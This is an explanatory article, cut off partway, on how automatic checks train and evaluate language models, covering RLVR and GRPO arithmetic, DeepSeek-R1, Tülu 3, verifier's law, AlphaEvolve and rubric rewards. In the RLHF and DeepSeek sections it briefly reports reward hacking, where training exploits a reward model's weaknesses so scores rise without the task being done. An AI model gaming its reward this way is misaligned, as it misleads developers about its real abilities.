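# How automatic checking shapes what AI is trained to do and how its progress is measured

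## How automatic checks are used to train and test AI

Automatic checking is the scoring of an AI system's work by a program rather than a person. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) depend on it for both training and testing. In one widely used training method, the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developers use the scores to make the model more likely to produce answers like the ones that scored well. In testing, researchers run the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and a program checks how many it got right. People could do the scoring in both cases, but a program is far faster and does it at a tiny fraction of the cost.

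Researchers have drawn two disputed claims from this dependence on automatic checks. The first is that AI improves mainly at work a program can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests (a strong version is called "verifier's law"). The second is that people who build benchmarks pick tasks that are easy to grade, so published scores give a skewed picture of progress. Judging either claim takes some knowledge of how training and testing use pass and fail results.

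### What a verifier is

A verifier is a program, a formal proof checker, or another model that scores an attempt. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) treats the verifier as a mathematical function that takes a candidate solution and returns 1 or 0.

The simplest verifier compares an answer with an answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes one for maths problems. The model must put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box. A program ignores the working and compares only the final answer with the reference answer, giving the attempt 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

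For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. DeepSeek also built tasks from real bug reports on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Each task included a description of the problem, the faulty code, and a set of tests, some or all of which the faulty code failed. A repair counts as correct if it passes every test.

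A formal proof checker can verify a proof even if nobody knew one beforehand. The proof has to be in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms mechanically that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. DeepSeek left proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

A program can also check the result of a game. The rules of backgammon determine who won, and a computer can play the next game immediately. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) points out that the classic textbooks of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) were built around problems like backgammon and Atari games, where the researcher could reset the simulator at will. Neither a win nor a correct final answer to a math problem shows which step deserved the credit.

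Unlike the other two examples, the answer key and the unit tests rely on information that someone prepared in advance to make checking easy. All such information, tests included, can be called an answer key. A finished Sudoku needs no key, since a program can check the grid against the rules. He and colleagues build on this difference. Most training sets pair each question with an answer, but theirs pairs each question with a verifier, which can handle problems with several valid solutions and check any number of new ones. In one of their tasks, the program generates a random grid of digits, and the model has to find the route from the top left corner to the bottom right with the lowest total, moving only right or down. The verifier computes the lowest total itself (24 for the sample grid they print) and compares it with the model's answer, so checking new grids takes no further human work.

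A task is checkable to the degree that it has a fast, inexpensive and accurate automatic check. Slow checks can limit training even when tests exist. DeepSeek did relatively little reinforcement learning on software engineering because running the evaluations took so long that it slowed down training. The company gives this as the reason R1 improved little over its predecessor on software engineering benchmarks.

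### One step of training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model in a loop that includes a verifier. In each round, the trainer draws a prompt, such as a maths problem, from a pool. The model writes several complete attempts, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random. The verifier marks each attempt 1 or 0. A formula turns the marks into weights, and an optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make positively weighted attempts more probable and negatively weighted ones less probable.

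The best-known formula belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods trained a second model to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that model and compares each attempt with the others on the same prompt:

weight of an attempt = (its mark − the group's mean mark) ÷ the group's standard deviation

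Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The mean mark is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how much the marks disagree, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, about +1.73, and each fail gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, about −0.58. The weights sum to zero: two strong pushes towards the passes balance six weak pushes away from the fails. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

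| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Weight of a pass | Weight of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

(In the top and bottom rows the division would be zero by zero. In practice trainers add a tiny number to the denominator, and the weights come out as zero.)

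A rare pass on a hard problem and a rare failure on an easy one therefore both get a large weight. The weight applies to every token of the attempt, so if a passing attempt contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the update makes the mistake more probable along with everything else. Training separates the useful steps from the useless ones only over many attempts.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the combined effect of all this for one prompt. The direction of the update is the average parameter change that would make a passing attempt more probable, minus the same average for failing attempts. The multiplier on that difference is exactly the group's standard deviation, so the model moves most when passes and failures are evenly split and less when the split is lopsided. Their result leaves out two standard safeguards,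 a cap on how much any single update can change the model and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so about 5.3 million attempts had to be marked. A person who spent five minutes marking each attempt, working without a break, would need about fifty years.

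### Why the difficulty has to be right

When all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every weight is zero. There is no successful attempt to move towards, or no failed one to move away from, and the model learns nothing from that problem on that step. (Strictly, the penalty for drifting can still act. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 190 maths problems for which 512 attempts had all agreed. The reward signal vanished, and the penalty dominated what was left of the update.)

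If the model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts are all correct or all incorrect is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the chance of a mixed group as 0.992 for a problem that the model solves half the time. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, the chance is only 0.337, so about two groups in three are wasted. Real datasets contain many such problems. Bay and Yearick used the measured solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset to calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous.

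Trainers can respond by making more attempts at each problem, though this can take a lot of compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 attempts at a problem the model solves half the time capture 95% of the learning signal that unlimited attempts would give, while a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69. Alternatively, trainers can discard groups in which every attempt got the same result and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups with mixed results, as Yu and colleagues do in *DAPO* (2025). They also observed that the share of problems the model solves on every attempt keeps growing during training, so a pool of problems that suited the model at the start gradually becomes less useful.

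Researchers can also filter the tasks beforehand. He and colleagues had a language model write the code for their tasks, starting with about 100 topic keywords and eight tasks per keyword. They kept a task only if the solve rate fell as its difficulty setting rose, which removed many tasks that were trivial or impossible at every setting. After this filter and a separate quality review, 418 tasks remained.

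RLVR needs both an automatic check and a supply of problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. If a model never proves an open conjecture, even a flawless proof checker will give every attempt a zero. A mix of successes and failures doesn't guarantee that the model will learn quickly, either. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that 35 of 156 hard-to-learn prompts had at least as many useful steps as the average learnable prompt, yet the model improved on them slowly.

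### Learning from human preferences instead

Before RLVR, most reinforcement learning for chatbots was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers still use. In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer is Jacob Zuma, and another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that this may have changed. The person comparing them prefers the second answer.

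From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, usually a language model modified so that it outputs a single number. The fitting assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance. Only the gap between scores affects the predictions, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, again with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version.

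No person reads the attempts in this last stage either, so RLHF runs as automatically as RLVR. The two differ in how they produce the score. RLHF's reward model estimates what people would prefer, and it can score a poem or an apology as easily as a sum. But the score is only an estimate, and Liu and colleagues warn that training can exploit the reward model's weaknesses. An RLVR program that compares two numbers can score far fewer kinds of work, but it applies the same rule to every attempt.

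DeepSeek used both for R1. Rules scored the reasoning tasks, and reward models scored general ones such as creative writing and role-play. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, which ran for 1,700 steps, DeepSeek brought in the preference-based rewards only for the final 400, having found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking: a rising score without the task done as intended. (Rubrics and model judges, which try to bring something like a check to open-ended work, fall between the two methods.)

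### From Tülu 3 to 2026

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept the training objective of RLHF but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which gave a fixed reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They credit earlier work that rewarded correct maths answers or used the results of running code, and describe their own contribution as extending the approach to several kinds of task within a general-purpose training recipe.

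The training set had about 30,000 prompts. Some were school-level word problems from GSM8K, and some were harder competition problems from MATH. The rest were instructions with constraints that a program can verify, in the style of the IFEval benchmark.

The gains were modest. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, from 42.0 to 43.7 on MATH and from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, while the average across all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter version didn't improve on GSM8K, probably because it already scored 93.5. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verified rewards, the results were worse than with verified rewards alone. On this evidence, RLVR was a final step that slightly improved particular skills.

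DeepSeek-R1 changed that impression in January 2025. A paper by He and colleagues names it and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as the pioneers. R1-Zero, a companion model to R1, started from a model that had only learned to predict text, and it was trained without worked demonstrations. It was rewarded only for correct answers and for using the required format. During training, its success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are all numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, though nobody had supplied examples of either.

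The verifier may account for only part of this. DeepSeek notes that the starting model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible attempts for the reinforcement learning to select from. That fits the arithmetic above, in which a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

The full R1 went through several more stages, and its training data show how the kind of check decides what goes in:

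| Kind of task | Prompts | How DeepSeek scored an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final answer against a reference answer |
| Code | 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug fixes | Test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Choice among four to eight options |
| Logic | 15,000 | Chosen option, number or other automatically checkable answer |
| General | 66,000 on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness | Reward models |

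By 2026, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is routine in published research on reasoning models. Bay and Yearick call GRPO "the workhorse of current verifiable reasoning training", and the survey by Liu and colleagues covers RLVR among the main extensions of RLHF. RLVR has also spread to people with small budgets. Lambert and colleagues used 256 graphics processors for the reinforcement learning of their largest model, whereas Verma's book is about doing RLVR on one or a few. It is harder to say how much the strongest commercial models rely on it. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2024 that training recipes were the least transparent part of the business, and papers from outside the companies can't supply the missing details.

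### How a benchmark uses the same component

Benchmark builders start with an ability they want to measure, such as school mathematics. They collect tasks that seem to require it and attach an answer key or a set of tests to each. They also fix the wording of the prompt, the number of solved examples it includes, the number of attempts the model gets, and the rule for extracting an answer from the model's output. Then they run each model under the same conditions and average its scores.

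An RLVR training set is built in almost the same way, apart from the last step. The suite that Lambert and colleagues assembled to test Tülu 3 has 19 entries, and most use the kinds of check described above. School maths is scored by exact match with the known answer. HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, is scored by whether any of ten attempts at a task passes the tests. Two entries report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to another model's.

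Developers run a benchmark many times, so it needs a cheap check, just as training does. While training the smaller Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues evaluated it every 100 steps and kept the version with the best overall results on MATH and IFEval. With human graders, each evaluation would have meant hiring people to read thousands of answers.

Sometimes the same automatic check is used in both training and testing. The GSM8K benchmark has a training part and a test part. For the training part, Lambert and colleagues compared the last number the model produced with the answer key, and the test part also uses an exact match. For MATH, they reused the benchmark's own scoring logic as the training reward. The training and test questions differ, so a higher test score does show more than memory. But a mistake in the shared rule would affect both the training and the measurement, and the score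 would go up without revealing it. As precautions, they removed benchmark questions from their training data and kept seven of the 19 benchmarks unseen until the models were finished.

### False passes and false fails

A check can err by accepting bad work (a false pass) or rejecting good work (a false fail).

False fails often come from problems extracting the answer from the text. In the grid task of He and colleagues, the verifier accepts only digits between two answer tags, so an attempt that found the best route but wrote "24 points" between the tags would score 0. Extraction problems also affect benchmarks. When He and colleagues re-ran a model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, they found that an earlier paper had reported too low a score for it because of problems with answer extraction.

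Multiple-choice questions easily produce false passes. With four to eight options, as in DeepSeek's science questions, a blind guess is right between one time in eight and one time in four, and it earns the same mark as an answer the model knew. Less obviously, a faulty program can pass because no test triggers the fault. False passes raise the reported score on a benchmark, and in training they also affect what the model learns. One false pass among seven correctly failed answers gets the weight of +2.65 from the table above, though that figure doesn't show how much harm false passes do over a whole training run.

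DeepSeek tried to reduce both false fails and false passes when it built tests for programming problems. It had collected 7,655 problems from two competition sites, Codeforces and AtCoder, which don't publish their test cases, so it had an older model write programs to generate candidate tests. It then checked these tests against solutions already known to be correct or incorrect. To reduce false fails, it deleted any test that gave the wrong result for a correct solution. From the remaining tests, it chose ones that exposed incorrect solutions, to reduce false passes. The method requires both correct and incorrect human solutions, and it can only guard against the kinds of mistake that appear in the incorrect ones.

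## The view that AI improves fastest where answers can be checked

DeepSeek built tests for thousands of programming problems because reinforcement learning can't use an attempt that has no score. Some researchers therefore predict that the better the automatic check on a kind of work, the sooner AI will do that work well. This prediction is best known from two short essays from 2025, one by Jason Wei, an AI researcher, and one by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla.

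### Verifier's law

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* begins with tasks that are far easier to check than to do. A team of engineers needs years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly find out whether it works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay may even take longer than writing it.

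Wei's law makes two claims. The ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". And AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks "verifiable" down into five properties, and here is how three tasks fare on them:

| Property | Competition maths problem with an answer key | Software patch with tests | Dietary advice |
|---|---|---|---|
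| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly. Everyone wants the bug gone, but programmers disagree about what makes a good fix | Partly. People weigh health, pleasure and cost differently |
| Fast: a check takes seconds | Yes | Sometimes. A large test suite can take many minutes | No. A proper trial takes years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, given enough computers | Barely. Every diet needs its own volunteers |
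| Low noise: the score follows quality closely | Yes for the answer, no for the working | Depends on how much the tests cover | No. Volunteers stray from the diet and differ in many other ways |
| Continuous reward: the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them | No | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Yes, for example by the change in blood pressure |

Continuous reward is the property that dietary advice meets best and the maths problem doesn't meet at all, yet nobody would expect a model to learn nutrition by trial and error before it learns algebra. So the properties can't all matter equally, and Wei doesn't say how much each one counts. He concedes that most benchmarks lack a continuous reward, and suggests averaging the passes and fails over many problems. The average is a smooth measure of how good a model is, but it can't rank two wrong answers to the same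 problem, which a continuous reward must do.

The maths column also depends heavily on having an answer key. Kim argues in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without one, checking a competition problem is almost as hard as solving it, because a checker would mostly need to see how the solver reached the answer. With software, a lot depends on who wrote the tests. Alperen Keles, whose blog Wei recommends, doubts that two people would ever write the same tests for the same system.

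### Karpathy's three conditions

Karpathy reaches a similar conclusion in *Verifiability* from the history of computing. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job was whether a programmer could write down the rules for doing it, as with typing and bookkeeping. With neural networks, the developer writes down an objective instead, and training searches for a network that meets it. The best predictor now, in his view, is whether a program can check if an attempt succeeded, because developers can then train a model on repeated attempts.

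Karpathy says practice needs an environment that is resettable (the model can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (some automatic process scores each attempt). Much of this overlaps with Wei's list, but resetting is new. A negotiation with a supplier has a clear and prompt result, but nobody can repeat it hundreds of times with the same supplier. Unlike Wei, Karpathy doesn't require everyone to agree on what a good solution is. One of his examples of a verifiable quantity is the time people spend watching videos, which a computer can measure perfectly, though few people would accept it as a measure of a good video.

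A model may still improve at a task that fails these conditions, in two ways. It may generalise, so that practice on maths and code happens to make it better at planning a product launch. Karpathy treats this as a matter of luck, "fingers crossed", and experiments on transfer try to find out how often it happens. The model may also learn to imitate examples people have written, which he calls the weaker means. A model that imitates good essays gets no signal about which of its own essays was better, so the training doesn't push it to surpass its examples. He therefore expects maths and code to advance quickly, possibly beyond the best experts, while creative work, strategy and anything that needs common sense and context lag behind. This uneven progress is usually called "jagged".

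### Why a better check should speed up learning

Wei's explanation is that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of signal. Arithmetic with the numbers for R1-Zero shows what each property contributes.

Training at this size needs a check that is fast and can handle many attempts at once. If the check took a week at each of that run's 10,400 steps, the run would last 200 years, even if all 512 attempts in a step were checked at the same time. If the check took only a minute but could handle just one attempt at a time, each step would need eight and a half hours, and the run would last about ten years.

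Noise in the check weakens each training step. If the check gives the wrong mark a quarter of the time, good attempts average 0.75 and bad ones 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, so the gap the model learns from is halved. If the check is wrong half the time, the gap disappears. A continuous reward helps most when a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, because it can still favour the attempt that came closest.

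This argument holds up well for speed, scale and noise, but "a lot of signal" overstates what the method provides. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit of information, and it arrives only at the end of an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Ordinary text prediction gives the model a target at every token. Karpathy himself argued that reinforcement learning is terrible and that everything else is much worse, in an October 2025 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The advantage of checkable tasks comes more from the number of training steps they allow than from how much the model learns in each one.

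### AlphaEvolve: searching on a single problem

Wei's main public example is AlphaEvolve, a system from Google. One of the problems it has worked on asks for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain how such a search runs:

1. The user writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs a candidate program and gives it a numerical score. The user also supplies a crude starting program and a description of the problem.
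2. A language model takes some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions of them.
3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best ones go back to the language model for another round.

Searching among programs can help even when the goal is an object such as an arrangement of hexagons. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a network with 50 points, as many links as possible, and no loops of three or four links. The best such network can be described in a short program, but most of the mediocre ones where an ordinary search would get stuck cannot, so a search among programs tends to avoid them.

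For most of their problems, they went further and made each program a search method. The program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and it was scored on the best one it found. One slow call to the language model could then lead to millions of quick trials.

The language model's parameters stay the same, and only the collection of programs improves. Wei sums up the difference from ordinary machine learning as "train=test". Training a model on the test questions normally ruins the test, which is meant to measure how the model does on new questions. With an unsolved problem, there are no new questions, and one good answer is enough, even if the method that found it is useless for anything else.

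Kim distinguishes AlphaEvolve, where a program can check the problem someone wants solved, from RLVR, where the checkable problems are only practice for others that have no answer key. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence for the second claim in Wei's law, that checkable problems get solved, but it has little bearing on the first, about the ease of training.

The results are mixed even for the second claim. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, all with an evaluator. It matched the best known solution in most cases, beat it in several and fell short in others. It did best where the score was smooth, so that a slightly better program got a slightly better score, and it sometimes struggled elsewhere. That supports Wei's fifth property, but it also means that a fast and accurate check wasn't enough by itself. Difficulty mattered too. On one simple problem, runs with a cheap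 language model beat the published record for a few dollars, but on a harder one the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

In a more ambitious version of the search, AlphaEvolve looked for a program that works for every size of a problem, and an evaluator scored each program on a range of sizes. No evaluator can test infinitely many sizes, so a high score doesn't prove that the program works for all of them. In one case, the researchers therefore had to switch to a different verifier. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that AlphaEvolve's construction was correct, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean for a formal check.

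Somebody also has to write the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, describes them spending many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would lead the system to valid solutions. The two accounts may cover different kinds of problem, since a scientific question often doesn't come with a number to minimise, as a packing puzzle does.

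The method doesn't seem to depend on anything specific to Google. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of the same type, claims that the system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. The method can also be applied to ordinary software. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described how Tobias Lütke, the head of the shopping-software company Shopify, used a coding agent to speed up Liquid, a 20-year-old piece of the company's software. The agent had 974 unit tests to check whether it had broken anything and a script that measured speed. After about 120 automated experiments, the software ran 53% faster on the benchmark. Willison comments that such a script turns "make it faster" into a goal an agent can act on.

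### The record

FrontierMath Tier 4 is probably the most striking evidence for the law. It is the hardest level of a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, and consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

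The two scores come from different problem sets. Epoch had published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, to deal with errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain much of the rise. If Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems as the rest, and the early models got no credit for any of them, their score of 5% would rise to only about 9% when counting just the sound problems.

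There is weaker evidence for the other half of the pattern, slow progress where checks are poor. Scale AI, a company that sells data and training environments to AI developers, contrasts rapid gains in maths and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. Its *New Frontier of AI*, the abstract of a talk at the 2026 ICLR conference, cites a test in which agents could automate only about 2.5% of real freelance work, and recommends the company's own environments. Scale AI therefore has a commercial interest in the claim, and a low score at one date doesn't establish slow progress. The score on FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, was 5% only fourteen months before the benchmark was saturated.

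### The missing comparison group

The word "proportional" is too precise for this law. Ease of training could mean computing power, money, the number of attempts or months of work, and verifiability has no unit. If a check takes one second instead of two, nobody can say whether the task has become twice as verifiable. The law can only describe a tendency for better checks to make training easier, other things being equal.

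Wei finds the tendency easy to believe because most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved. He then says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have his first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. This removes most of the evidence for the tendency, because if nearly every benchmark is easy to grade, nearly every solved benchmark will be too, whether or not easy grading contributed to the progress. Similarly, a doctor who gave the same drug to every patient and saw most of them recover couldn't tell whether the drug helped without knowing how untreated patients did.

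The comparison group for testing this view would be benchmarks that are hard to grade but otherwise similar, and few exist, for reasons that are disputed. The shortage also makes some progress harder to see. If models improved a great deal at strategic advice, no chart would show it as neatly as FrontierMath scores show progress in maths.

FrontierMath alone can't supply the missing evidence. Its answers were as easy to check in July 2025, when models scored 5%, as in September 2026. Checkability may well have been necessary for the rise in scores, but it stayed the same while the models changed.

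### Data, money and attention

Ease of checking is not the only way maths and code differ from strategy and creative writing. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, businesses pay well for help with coding, and AI companies have assigned many people to improving AI's coding ability. Any of these could produce fast progress in coding.

In an April 2026 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy contrasted OpenAI's best coding model, which can restructure a whole code base in an hour, with its voice mode, which gets silly questions wrong. He gave two reasons for the gap: code has explicit rewards, such as passing tests, and it is worth more to business customers, so the largest part of the team works on it. Willison noted that the voice mode also runs on a much older and weaker model, so those two reasons can't explain the whole gap.

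Later that month Karpathy spoke to company founders at an event held by the investment firm Sequoia, and this time he had examples from within a single model. Models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry". Newer ones, asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, recommend walking, although the car has to be there. (In one transcript, *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), he names Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as the model that can refactor 100,000 lines of code and still get this wrong.)

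These examples don't fit well with the idea that AI is good at whatever can be checked. A program can count the letters in a word instantly and without error, and answers to the car-wash question could be checked against a one-word key. Models failed at both, presumably because nobody had trained them on such questions, and Karpathy believes that developers have since patched the strawberry error. The failures are consistent with Wei's law, which is about how easy training would be if someone did it, but not with the looser forecast people draw from it, that checkability alone determines where AI will be strong.

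OpenAI's models became much better at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy, relying on public reports rather than inside knowledge, attributes this to a large amount of chess data that somebody added to the text the model learned to predict. Chess is as checkable as a task can be, but if he's right, the improvement came from imitation, which he had called the weaker route, and the decisive factor was what went into the training data.

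In the talk he settled on "some combination" of two things: "verifiable" plus "labs care". *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), which he posted afterwards, has a longer version:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

An AI model drafted that summary and Karpathy read it over, so the formula deserves less weight than his spoken words. Like Wei's law, it has no units. But unlike "plus", multiplication means that there is no spike if any factor is zero. AI would therefore not improve at a perfectly checkable task that no laboratory trains on.

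Attention could explain the record without ruling out checkability. Companies may put people on coding partly because tests make their work more productive. Checkability would then have some of its effect through attention, and an analysis that held attention constant would underestimate the effect of checkability. Commercial value is easier to separate from checkability, since businesses would want working software whether or not a program could test it.

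One remark in the talk comes closer to a fair comparison because it stays within a single field. Karpathy finds that code from current models works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle, and when he asked a model to keep simplifying a small program, it couldn't. He guesses that training includes no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. Working code and elegant code have much the same data and customers, so it is harder to explain the gap between them by differences in either. This is still one programmer's impression, and laboratories may also have cared less about elegance.

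### What would count against the law

Keles thinks prime factorisation is a counterexample to this view. A computer can quickly check a proposed factorisation, even of a huge number, by multiplying the factors together and confirming that each is prime. But he doesn't expect a model to learn to factorise huge numbers by practice, because a failed check doesn't show how wrong the answer was. In chess or programming, a model can compare a better attempt with a worse one and learn from the difference. He concludes that the limit is "verifiable progress" rather than verifiability.

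He overstates the case a little, since mathematicians have methods much faster than trying every divisor, though none works on the largest numbers used in cryptography. Wei could reply that factorisation lacks a continuous reward, which is one of the criteria on his own list. He could also reply that the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", which may exclude factorisation. The second reply is a little too convenient, because if every checkable task that AI fails to solve is counted as impossible, no failure can ever count against the law.

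A fair test would use tasks that people already do routinely, so that nobody could call them impossible afterwards. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within "the next few years". He would be wrong if AI still couldn't do one of these routine tasks in the 2030s, even though the task had a fast, accurate check and a graded score and there had been well-funded attempts to train on it.

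The claim about ease of training can be tested directly. Researchers could train several copies of a model on the same set of tasks, all of which have an excellent check, with the same computing budget. For some copies, they would make the check worse by delaying the scores, flipping some of them at random, or replacing a graded score with a pass or fail. Data, difficulty and commercial value would be the same for every copy. If the copies with the worse checks learned just as fast, that would be strong evidence against the law.

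The opposite experiment would test Karpathy's addition by training a model on a checkable task that the big laboratories have ignored. He told the founders that such tasks exist, but declined to name any. He also said that they could train a model on one themselves, and that the technique "just works". Repeated success on such tasks would show that checkability can produce a lot of improvement without the laboratories' attention, while repeated failure would be evidence against checkability as the main cause.

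In the same talk he said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, with a panel of AI judges. If so, there is no fixed set of uncheckable tasks on which the law predicts slow progress. Progress on a task would depend heavily on how good a check people can build for it and the resources that takes.

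## The view that checks can be built for tasks without an answer key

Wei argues, much as Karpathy does, that preparation, such as writing tests in advance, makes a task easier to check. Research groups have since built checks for medical advice, instructions with many parts, office work on a computer and written mathematical proofs. They had language models do much of the preparation, because paying experts to write checks for tens of thousands of training tasks would be too expensive.

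### Rubrics as rewards

A doctor who marks a student's answer to a clinical question looks for several things, such as the right diagnosis, a safe dose and a warning about side effects. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a list like this into a reward for reinforcement learning. Each question gets its own rubric, a set of yes-or-no criteria with weights. A model judge reads the answer and gives each criterion a 1 if the answer meets it and a 0 if not. Then:

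reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and the last. Its reward is (5 + 2) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. An answer that meets only the middle one gets 0.3. A pass-or-fail check would give both answers 0. Ordinary RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion, such as matching the answer key. The rest of the training is standard GRPO, with 16 answers to each question.

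OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Gunjal and colleagues gave the models a reference answer to each question, so the models didn't have to work out what a good answer was. One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The two most heavily weighted criteria in the rubric are using that formula and recommending about 150. This rubric is therefore an answer key split into separate criteria, and it could be written only because somebody already knew the answer.

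When a reference answer has little detail, the model that writes the rubric has to supply more of the content itself. For a chemistry question about boric acid, the reference answer was one sentence, which o3-mini expanded into seven criteria. The question contains the word "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of "emulsifiers". One criterion, weighted 4 out of 5, requires the answer to explain what immulcifiers do.

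### What the rubrics added

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and compared their best version with the same model trained using a judge that marked each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer. In relative terms, their version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations graded against physician-written rubrics, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

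In that best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula above. The weights don't seem to matter much either. In a separate test, training without them gave a HealthBench score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% with the full rubric.

A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training questions from HealthBench itself, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

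| What the judge had to go by in training | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The middle row matters most for the view that checks can be built, because the score rose by 8.1 points even though nobody supplied an answer. But a plain reference answer did almost as well. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric version as significantly better than the reference answer alone, which is generous for a gap of 0.3 points. Rubrics did best when the model writing them had a good answer to work from.

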